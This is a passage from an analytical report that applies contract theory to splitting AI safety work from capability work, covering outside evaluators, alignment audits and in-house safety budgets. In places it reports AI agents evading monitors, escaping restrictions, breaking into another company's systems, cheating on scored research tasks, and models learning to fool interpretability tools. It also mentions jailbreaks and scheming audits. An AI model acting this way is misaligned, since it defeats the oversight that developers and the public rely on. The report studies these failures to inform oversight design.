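| Success | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |

After a success, the gain from monitoring is half as large, so the bonus has to double. The rent rises from 1 to 3 because the monitors now have a 0.6 chance of earning the larger bonus without doing anything.

A separate safeguard team needs a bonus of 2.5 for success to make it work hard. A team that does both jobs must also gain 2.5 from successful safeguards, but it knows that they will raise its monitoring rent from 1 to 3. That increase supplies 2 of the 2.5, so the safeguard bonus can fall to 0.5. The funder expects to pay 4 in total, compared with 5.6 for separate teams.

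In this example, half of the increase in rent comes from the smaller gain from monitoring, and half from the higher chance of a clean year without it. In the first version of the model, Schmitz (2012) changes only the gain. If the chance of a clean year without monitoring stayed at 0.4 and monitoring raised it to only 0.6 after a success, the rent would be 2 and the safeguard bonus 1.5. One team would still be cheaper, at 4 compared with 4.8.

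The result changes when success makes the later effort more effective. Suppose successful safeguards come with better logs, so that monitoring raises the chance of a clean year from 0.4 to 0.9. The monitoring bonus then falls to 2 and the rent to 0.8. A team with both jobs would lose some rent by succeeding with the safeguards, so its safeguard bonus would have to rise to 2.7. The funder should therefore hire two teams, even though the tasks help each other.

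A combined team will work for a small safeguard bonus only if it trusts the funder to pay well for monitoring later. Once the safeguards have succeeded, monitoring costs the funder 4 in expected pay and raises the chance of a clean year by 0.2. If the funder values a clean year at 15, that increase is worth only 3, so the funder would rather cancel the monitoring. But at the start of the project, the funder gains by promising to pay for monitoring, because the promise lowers the safeguard bonus. A government with yearly budgets may find such a promise hard to keep. Schmitz avoids the issue by assuming that success is valuable enough for the funder to want effort at every stage.

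### When effort does the damage

In the example, the monitors' job changes only if the safeguards succeed. Suppose instead that every patch changes how the model behaves, so the monitors' records of normal use go out of date whether or not the patches work. Schmitz finds that when the work itself causes trouble in this way, two agents are better for conflicting tasks.

Suppose effort on the safeguards lowers the chance of a clean year by 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.6 with monitoring and from 0.4 to 0.2 without it. Monitoring still raises that chance by 0.4, so its bonus stays at 2.5. A team with both jobs expects a monitoring rent of 1 if it neglects the safeguards and 0.5 if it works on them. The safeguard bonus must cover this loss as well as the cost of effort, so it rises to 3.75. A separate safeguard team loses nothing when the monitors' job gets harder, so a bonus of 2.5 is still enough.

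The two cases can be hard to tell apart. If a new training method makes a model harder to test, the cause may be the method's success, since a more capable model has more ways to misbehave. It may also be months of hurried, undocumented changes, which would hinder the testers even if the method failed.

Pi (2014), in *Job design with sequential tasks and outcome externalities revisited*, looks at cases where success in the earlier task raises the costs of the later one. If success raises the marginal cost of effort, one agent is better, as in Schmitz's main case. If it raises a fixed cost, and the increase is not too large, two agents are better.

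The effect on rent suggests why. If successful safeguards raise the cost of monitoring effort from 1 to 1.5, the monitoring bonus rises to 3.75 and the rent to 1.5, which gives a combined team another reason to succeed. But if successful safeguards require the monitors to spend 0.5 on equipment whether or not they work hard, the bonus stays at 2.5 and the rent falls to 0.5, so a combined team would be better off if its safeguards failed.

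*Another Look at Job Design with Conflicting Tasks* (Pi, 2018) studies cases where success in the first task changes the chance that the later task succeeds without effort, and gets different results from Schmitz's. The rent formula again suggests why. If successful safeguards lowered the chance of a clean year by 0.1 both with and without monitoring, the bonus would stay the same but the rent would fall from 1 to 0.75, which favours two teams. When the damage comes from success, the funder therefore needs to know whether success raises or lowers the rent in the later job.

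### Lower rents when one agent does everything

Giving one agent several tasks can save money even if the tasks do not affect each other. Balmaceda credits the argument to a 2001 paper by Laux, in which an agent with several independent tasks earns a bonus only if all of them succeed. Take two tasks in which effort costs 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. Two agents with one task each need a bonus of 2.5 apiece and together earn a rent of 2. A single agent who must succeed at both tasks has a 0.64 chance of earning the bonus with effort on both and a 0.16 chance with effort on neither. That agent needs a bonus of about 4.17 and earns a rent of only about 0.67. The rent is lower because the single agent risks the whole bonus by neglecting either task.

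Balmaceda reaches a similar conclusion for a project whose only visible result is success or failure, which depends on effort in several tasks. If a different agent does each task, the funder has to pay each of them a bonus for the same success. A single agent needs only one bonus, and its rent is never higher than the separate agents' combined rent.

The exception arises when tasks are complements, meaning that effort on one makes effort on the other more productive. A bonus large enough to make a single agent work on one task then makes it work on all of them, so the funder can get only full effort or none. With separate agents, the funder can pay for some tasks and not others. Separate agents are therefore better if success isn't valuable enough to justify hard work on every task. For example, a funder might want careful training but only light testing for a model with a narrow, low-risk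 use.

These savings depend on a result that reflects both tasks. If a bonus is paid when "the model works and causes no harm in its first year", but harm seldom shows up that soon, a single agent could neglect safety and still expect most of the money. Balmaceda also discusses work by Ratto and Schnedler, in which the manager can measure only total output but also cares how the agent produces it. A single agent then shifts effort to the easiest task, and the manager may need two agents to get the desired mix. A funder who sees mainly capability scores is in a position closer to this manager's.

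### Builders who must operate what they build

The choice of one or two agents also affects what a builder does early on to make later work cheaper. *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (Hart, 2003) compares hiring one company to build a prison and another to run it with hiring one company to do both. During construction, the builder can make two kinds of investment that its contract with the government does not cover. Useful investments, such as a better building, improve the service and lower running costs, while harmful ones lower running costs but make the service worse. Hart's example of a harmful investment is an electric fence that reduces the need for guards but that the government may not have wanted.

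A company that only builds the prison makes neither investment, because someone else gets the savings. If it also runs the prison, it makes both, but it makes too much of the harmful one. It also makes too little of the useful one, because it ignores the benefit to the public.

A laboratory that must monitor its own model after release would face the same choices. During training, it might keep better records so that its monitors could investigate incidents quickly. It might also tune the model to set off fewer alarms without making it safer. Suppose the records cost 1, save the monitors 1.5 and benefit the public by 2, a net gain of 2.5. Suppose the tuning costs 1, saves the monitors 2 and harms the public by h, a net loss of h − 1. Making one agent responsible for both training and monitoring is worthwhile if h is below 3.5, but a funder that cannot measure safety well will rarely know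 h.

Hart concludes that separate contracts are better when the government can specify the building well but not the service, and a combined contract is better when it can specify the service well but not the building. He suggests that separate contracts suit prisons and schools, and that a combined contract perhaps suits hospitals. By this reasoning, a combined contract would be better for AI when the funder can define good monitoring precisely, for example by the time taken to respond to a reported misuse. Separate contracts would be better when monitoring requires judgement about dangers that nobody has listed.

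Hoppe, Kusterer and Schmitz tested Hart's model in an experiment with 400 participants, which Kusterer also reports. They chose numbers for which the combined contract should do better, and participants with that contract did make both investments more often and produce a higher total value. A builder that was the main contractor and paid an operator invested much like a company that did both jobs, but investment was lower, as under separate contracts, when the operator was the main contractor and paid a builder. A laboratory that has to pay for outside monitoring from its own fee may therefore keep the incentive to make its model easy to monitor, though it also gains the power to choose its monitor.

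### Questions for choosing between one agent and two

A funder can narrow down the choice for a particular pair of tasks by asking the following.

- Can it observe a result that depends on effort in each task? If it sees only capability results, the savings from combining tasks mostly disappear, and the earlier rule of separating well-measured work from badly measured work is the better guide.
- Would more staff solve the problem? If so, the tasks compete for hours, and a larger in-house safety team with a protected budget might be enough.
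- Would a good result in one task cost the agent money or embarrassment in the other? This is the case when engineers test their own filter, and it calls for a separate tester with something to gain from finding holes.
- Does the agent know how one task turned out before starting the other? If not, a direct conflict favours two agents, as in the sales experiment.
- If the earlier task had failed despite hard work, would the later task still have become harder? If so, effort does the damage and two agents are better.
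- If only success changes the later task, would the agent in the later job earn a higher or a lower rent afterwards? A higher rent favours one agent, provided that the funder can commit to paying it.
- Who pays when the finished system is hard to monitor? If the developer doesn't, it has little reason to make monitoring easier. If it does, the funder has to be able to tell a safer model from one that merely sets off fewer alarms.

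## Which safety work can be separated from capability work

The funder needs to know which safety work can be done outside the laboratory before choosing between one agent and two. Safety work includes testing a model by asking it for help with a cyberattack, securing the computers that store it, and rewriting the data that shape its behaviour. Outsiders can do some of these jobs with little more than a login, and others only with extensive access to the laboratory's systems and staff. A few jobs have to stay with whoever runs the training.

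### Doing safety work and checking it

Doing safety work means changing the model or the systems around it, for example by removing harmful examples from the training data, building a filter or restricting access to a server. Checking produces information about the model without changing it. A tester who gets past a filter has checked it, and the engineer who then repairs the filter is doing safety work.

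Checking is easier to separate than repair, because a checker only needs to see what an agent making repairs needs authority to change. Separating checking also helps more, because the problem with self-review arises when an agent checks its own work, not when it repairs it.

However, a check improves safety only if someone acts on the results. A funder who hires a contractor to find flaws still needs the developer to divert staff and computing power to fixing them, so effort substitution can recur at that stage.

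### Tests on a finished or nearly finished model

Testing for dangerous capabilities measures what a model could do in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a company's network. Testers need to give the model tasks and read its full answers, preferably using a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal can hide an ability. They don't need the training data or a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The main tests come shortly before release, but testers can begin earlier on checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training.

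Outsiders already do this work. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside testers early checkpoints and final release candidates of its o3 model. The testers included the American and British government institutes and three private organisations. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks to supplement its own. Some testers see more than customers do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, including each model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering).

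Outside testers can also check safeguards, but they need the exact version that customers will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute spent six hours finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. A funder's contract should therefore reserve time for a second test after any fixes.

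Outside researchers need closer access to test safeguards that operate inside the laboratory. The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026 to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. With access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Outsiders would have had trouble finding the flaw through the public product.

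An alignment audit tests how a model behaves when it has an opportunity or a reason to deceive people or work against them. Auditors can do much of this on a finished model by placing it in long simulated situations. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models this way in 2025, and Anthropic argued that no single team could think of all the useful scenarios. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That audit covered strategic deception and sabotage, and compared the model with pre-release checkpoints.

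A good result on such an audit is limited evidence, whoever carries it out. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users to an extreme degree. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem came to light only through users' reports (Goodfire, *On Optimism for Interpretability*). Some questions about alignment also can't be answered by examining the finished model alone. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a plan for Apollo to assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether models have tried to do so in internal use. Apollo needs training records for the first question and internal logs for the second.

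### Work that needs access inside the laboratory

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. They can do this at any stage, but they need the model's weights or recordings of its internal activity. To trace a behaviour to its cause, they also need training data and checkpoints.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data, checkpoints and recipes for its model Olmo 3. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire, an outside interpretability company, used them to study the effects of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This training had made Olmo more capable but also readier to comply with harmful requests, for instance when a user asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this readiness to pairs in which the preferred answer favoured complying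 with a harmful request. It also found changes that nobody had thought to test for, including a new willingness to write an unusual kind of fan fiction.

Nobody at Goodfire had to work for Ai2 to do this, but Goodfire relied on materials that frontier laboratories usually keep secret. A contractor would need deep access to do the same work at one of those laboratories.

Monitoring has to happen during a training run or soon after. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. According to the plan that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will be able to sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the records of OpenAI's own monitors, and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. An outside team can read such records and raise an alarm, but only someone who controls the run can stop it or change what it rewards.

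Security protects the model weights from theft and the laboratory's systems from its own models. The work is continuous and requires control over networks, accounts and machines. Outsiders can test the defences, as METR and Redwood did when they found a way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. But whoever controls the computers has to do the daily work, so a public funder that owned the data centre could run at least part of the security instead of the laboratory.

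Investigating an incident requires logs, the model version involved and conversations with the people who were there. The case for having an outsider investigate is strong, because the developer would otherwise judge its own mistakes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate.

An investigation like this depends on staff who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including one whose job was to coordinate with METR. He says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports both accounts without settling which is right. Either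 way, the remaining staff have reason to be careful about what they tell an investigator, and even complete access to logs would not fully make up for that.

### The argument that alignment training cannot be separated

Alignment training is the hardest task to place, because it is doing, not checking, and it alters the same weights as capability training. The argument for leaving it with the developer has three premises:

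1. Alignment training is part of making the model useful.
2. The methods that improve alignment also raise capability.
3. Alignment training must change the training run, which only the developer controls.

If all three hold, a separate agent for alignment would be duplicating the developer's work or interfering with it.

The first premise is largely true. Developers use preference training to make a model helpful and concise as well as safe, so two parties with separate contracts would be training the same model toward different goals. But the Olmo case shows that usefulness and safety can conflict directly within a single stage of training, and under some conditions such a conflict is a reason to hire two agents. The same people need not be paid for both kinds of work just because both shape the same model, as a magazine can pay a writer and a fact-checker to work on the same article.

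### Do alignment methods raise capability?

The usual evidence for the second premise comes from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the direction along which the models differed most. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

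| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
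| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was about 0.68. By that standard, the first three safety benchmarks in the table seem to measure mainly capabilities. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety benchmarks they studied do so. A laboratory could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

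The study supports the second premise less than it may seem to. More capable models scored higher on some safety tests, but the study compares models rather than training methods, so this doesn't show that safety training makes models more capable. On the tests closest to deception and misuse, more capable models either did no better or did worse.

Later studies also find a loose connection between capability and safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two academic knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated retail customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers added newer models, for a total of about 40, the two safety correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, so neither looks stable.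 Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety by developer. That fits the view that developers' choices matter, though the comparison can't show that those choices caused the differences.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict.

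So the second premise is true of only some alignment work. The developer already has a commercial reason to do that work, so the funder may not need to pay anyone else for it. The developer has the least incentive to do the rest, and the premise gives no reason to leave it to the developer. Ren and colleagues similarly advise safety researchers to move away from problems that larger models are likely to solve anyway.

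### Who has to change the training run?

The third premise is true of the final step, because only someone who controls the training run can apply the change. But another party could design it. For example, a contractor might write training examples or a scoring rule, and the developer might train with them and return the resulting checkpoint for testing.

Some decisions can't be passed back and forth like this because they affect both capability and safety. OpenAI recently changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before writing each piece of their chain of thought. Understanding AI reports that this seems to make the models more capable but may make their reasoning harder for people to follow. A contractor who arrived after that decision could do little about it.

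The order of training also matters. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) finds that safety training can increase or decrease the harmful behaviour a model learns in later reinforcement learning, depending on the design of the training environment. A contractor who delivered a well-behaved model halfway through development could not promise that it would stay that way. The funder would need to test the model again after the last stage of training, and would probably need a right to send it back.

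### Handing the work to automated researchers

The best evidence that someone other than the capability developers can design alignment training comes from an experiment with AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to repair, one at a time, in a small open model. The failures included deception, sycophancy, complying with jailbreaks and inventing facts.

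Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and tried again. The score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. A separate program rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them entirely.

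For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. These people had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

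A smaller test was closer to the running case. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could write data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet also used the audit to guide its search, which may have inflated the score, and the audit covered only those ten failures. Even so, a party that did not build the model was able to design this training data.

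This counts against the inseparability argument when applied to failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues in effect wrote a contract that included benchmarks, a minimum capability level, rules on permitted methods and a hidden final test. A human contractor could work to the same terms if the developer supplied a checkpoint and a way to train it repeatedly.

Writing such a contract takes skill, though. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise, so the funder would need several good benchmarks for each failure. The funder would also need to check for cheating. The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents re-ran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and in a few they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. A human contractor paid by the score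 would have the same incentives to cheat.

The study also weakens the reason for hiring a separate agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom would separate safety work because it is hard to measure. If a funder can measure a repair this well, it can pay the capability developer to make the repair and have someone else keep the hidden test. Separation matters more for the alignment work that the experiment left out.

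*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why that work is difficult to hand over. The results of some important alignment tasks are hard to judge, and conclusions can look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The paper is about research done by AI, but a funder would have a similar problem with a human contractor's report on a failure that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

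### Goodfire's work on OpenAI's training runs

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI falls between checking a developer's safety work and doing that work for it. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Goodfire, METR and Apollo, whose staff would assess its models with internal access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse the insides of its models during training, for debugging and alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

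Goodfire is only checking if it spots a strange pattern and reports it, but it has joined in the training if it helps an OpenAI engineer find the faulty data and choose a replacement. The arrangement gives some protection against effort substitution, because OpenAI's managers can't move another company's staff to a product launch. But debugging a training run may also improve capability. The arrangement also does little about self-review, since OpenAI is the main reader of the findings and decides what to do about them. A public funder could fix part of the self-review problem by requiring Goodfire to send the funder the same reports.

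Goodfire has stayed independent, although OpenAI reportedly discussed buying it for more than $5 billion, four times its valuation in February. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* summarises the report, which appeared in The Information. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it could sell to several developers. Selling to several developers gives Goodfire a reputation to protect outside OpenAI, and also an interest in keeping developers happy as customers.

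One technical reason to separate checking a model from building it is that a model trained to produce a clean reading on an interpretability tool may learn to fool the tool instead of behaving better. Two Goodfire researchers discuss this worry in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. They defend research on using interpretability in training, but say that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. A funder could reduce the risk by reserving some detection tools for outside auditors and forbidding the use of those tools in training.

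### The developers' case and the outsiders' case

Developers can argue that the people who built a training run know which of last week's changes probably caused a strange result, and can correct it the same day. Handing that work to an outsider would lose some of this knowledge. CNA notes that AI companies also worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. That worry is understandable with Goodfire, which wants to sell to several developers and has Anthropic as an investor.

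Outside researchers reply that someone with full internal access, but no shares in the company and no bonus tied to capability work, would see most of what the staff see and have less to lose from an unwelcome finding. Outsiders who worked with several laboratories could also keep those laboratories from each having to solve the same safety problem.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, stresses talking to staff because they "tell you what you're missing" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She criticised OpenAI's programme because only two of the four organisations in it seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations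 over time.

The developers' argument is convincing for work that changes a model during training, where delays are harmful and someone has to reconcile competing changes. It is much weaker for checking, since METR and Redwood found flaws in three weeks in a system that OpenAI's own staff had built and knew far better.

The table applies this distinction to each task. "Deep access" means access to checkpoints, internal records or staff that ordinary customers do not have.

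| Task | What it needs | When it happens | Could an outside party do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Use of the model, preferably without refusals | Late checkpoints and before release | Separable |
| Testing safeguards for customers | The exact version for release | Before release and after each repair | Separable |
| Auditing a finished model's behaviour | Use of the model, preferably with its chain of thought | Before and after release | Separable |
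| Interpretability | Weights or internal activity; training data to trace causes | Any stage | Separable with deep access |
| Reviewing a training run | Checkpoints, task attempts, monitoring records | During training or soon after | Separable with deep access |
| Testing internal monitoring and security | Code, documents, technical staff | Throughout development | Separable with deep access |
| Investigating incidents | Logs, the model involved, staff who can speak freely | After the event | Separable with deep access |
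| Designing training data for known failures | A checkpoint, repeated training, good benchmarks | After initial training | Separable with deep access |
| Choosing the architecture and combining all the training | Control of the whole run | From the first design to the last stage | Not separable |
| Stopping or changing a run | Control of the run | During training | Not separable |
| Daily security | Control of machines, networks and accounts | Always | Not separable from control of the computers |

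## How the developer's own safety spending changes after the split

Some safety work has to stay inside the laboratory, and the obvious way to separate it there is to give it to a safety team that earns no bonus for capability. But the laboratory's managers, who still answer for the company's capability and revenue, decide how much computing power the team gets, how many people it may hire and whether a launch waits for its results. Effort substitution therefore shifts from how engineers spend their time to how managers allocate the company's budget.

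Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power and earns *a* for each unit it spends on capability. Spending *s* units on safety is worth 8√*s* to the laboratory, because safety work prevents some costly failures. Management maximises *a*(100 − *s*) + 8√*s*, which gives *s* = 16/*a*². If *a* is 1, the safety team gets 16 units. If the market's reward for capability doubles, so that *a* is 2, the team gets only 4 units, even if it has the same members and they work as hard as before.

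A rule that safety must get at least 20 units would prevent this if management followed it. When a is 1, the rule leaves the laboratory about 0.2 worse off, since management would have chosen 16 without it. When a is 2, the laboratory is about 12.2 worse off. Management therefore has the strongest reason to evade the rule when it is most needed for safety.

### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power, so the team could make little progress without chips. Ilya Sutskever,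 OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, led the team with Jan Leike.

The team lasted less than a year. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. Its computing power came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

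Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, said they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities" and set out a different approach, with more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones.

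In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office that summer, lawmakers asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research. The company replied that it was keeping its promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one team. Altman also reaffirmed the 20% figure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

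The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's reading. OpenAI promised the 20% of computing power to "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so Superalignment was not entitled to all of it. But the announcement also described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of current models, which makes it hard to justify counting filters for today's products towards the 20%.

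Both accounts could be literally true. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The four years end in July 2027, so even in late 2026 OpenAI could say the deadline hadn't passed. The pledge was also a share of only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If its computing power grew tenfold afterwards, the whole pledge would amount to 2% of the new total.

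Kahn's sources were anonymous, and Leike had left in protest, so they may have given an unfavourable picture. But they agreed on the main fact, and OpenAI's claim about safety spending across the company is consistent with it. The reason the team got so little is less clear. Management may have wanted the chips for products or thought the research unpromising, as Altman and Brockman's preference for testing suggests. A public funder looking at the same budget from outside could not easily tell which reason applied.

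### OpenAI's safety teams after 2024

OpenAI folded Superalignment's work into its broader research, Goldman (2024) reported, citing Bloomberg, and several more safety researchers had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). At the end of that year, the company told Rosie Campbell it was dissolving her AGI Readiness team. Campbell later testified in court that she could have applied for other jobs at OpenAI but saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the cross-examination turned to the massive computing power that AI development requires, some of it supplied through deals with Microsoft. This is a serious point in the company's favour, because a safety team needs a frontier model to study and commercial revenue helps pay for one.

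OpenAI's head of Preparedness, the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, moved to healthcare work, and the company put all safety governance under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In February 2026, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* describes as an apparent successor to Superalignment.

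In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, while Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, prepared to leave. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

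The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts, and they agree that separate senior staff are in charge of areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI added that the team still exists and that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. Constantin was concerned that no single team had the whole picture any longer.

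Chen's argument is reasonable, since some decisions made early in training are hard for a later reviewer to undo. An executive in charge of both research and safety can bring a safety researcher into those decisions. But that executive is in the same position as the generalist in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. If the company judges the executive mainly by the AI models research delivers, every chip and engineer given to safety takes resources away from the work that counts most in that judgment, however committed the safety researchers are.

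### A comparison with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has also kept a distinct in-house team. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described their team's work on alignment research and tests for dangerous capabilities. A separate group, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for the company's current models. Both belonged to a larger safety organisation that Dragan led.

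This division protects long-term research from one kind of substitution, because a deadline for the next Gemini model affects the other group first. The team's headcount had grown by 39% in the previous year and by 37% in the first part of 2024, but those figures don't measure its access to chips. Its executive sponsor was Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind. Superalignment also had a cofounder, Sutskever, and Kahn's sources said that without him it had no one with enough influence to win computing power. The description of the DeepMind team also comes from its own leaders, who had no obvious reason to publicise refused requests.

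### Which protections would change the result

A ring-fenced budget is one that management may not move to other uses. A rule that ring-fences computing power would need to specify the unit, the period and the work that counts. An auditor could check, for example, whether a tenth of all chip-hours used each quarter went to projects that the safety team chose. The Superalignment pledge did not specify an annual amount, and the people who stood to lose chips decided how to interpret the pledge.

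Even a well-written budget rule covers only what it lists. Management could respect the chip quota and still move the best engineers to a product launch, or give the safety team its chips only when nobody else wants them. Management may also come to treat the required minimum as a limit on safety spending.

A separate reporting line lets the safety team reach the board without going through the head of research. That helps when senior managers don't know about a problem, but does little if they know and would launch anyway. Superalignment is a discouraging case, because one of its leaders, Sutskever, sat on the board when the team began. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips worsened after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and the attempt failed, which would mean its budget depended partly on a boardroom quarrel. Another said the trouble had been there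 from the start, which would mean that even a seat on the board wasn't enough to get the team its chips.

The safety team's power to delay a release can give management a selfish reason to fund the team, but only if the model stays unreleased until the team approves it. Suppose a team with few chips needs 12 weeks to check a model, a team with plenty needs 4, and each week of delay costs the laboratory 5. Giving the team plenty of chips then saves the laboratory 40 in delay costs.

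Now suppose the release goes ahead on schedule unless the team has found a serious flaw, which would delay it by 8 weeks at a cost of 40. The team has a 0.2 chance of finding one with few chips and a 0.6 chance with plenty, so the expected cost of delay rises from 8 to 24. Management now saves 16 in expected delay costs by giving the team few chips. Letting the team object to a release, without requiring its approval, may therefore make the budget problem worse.

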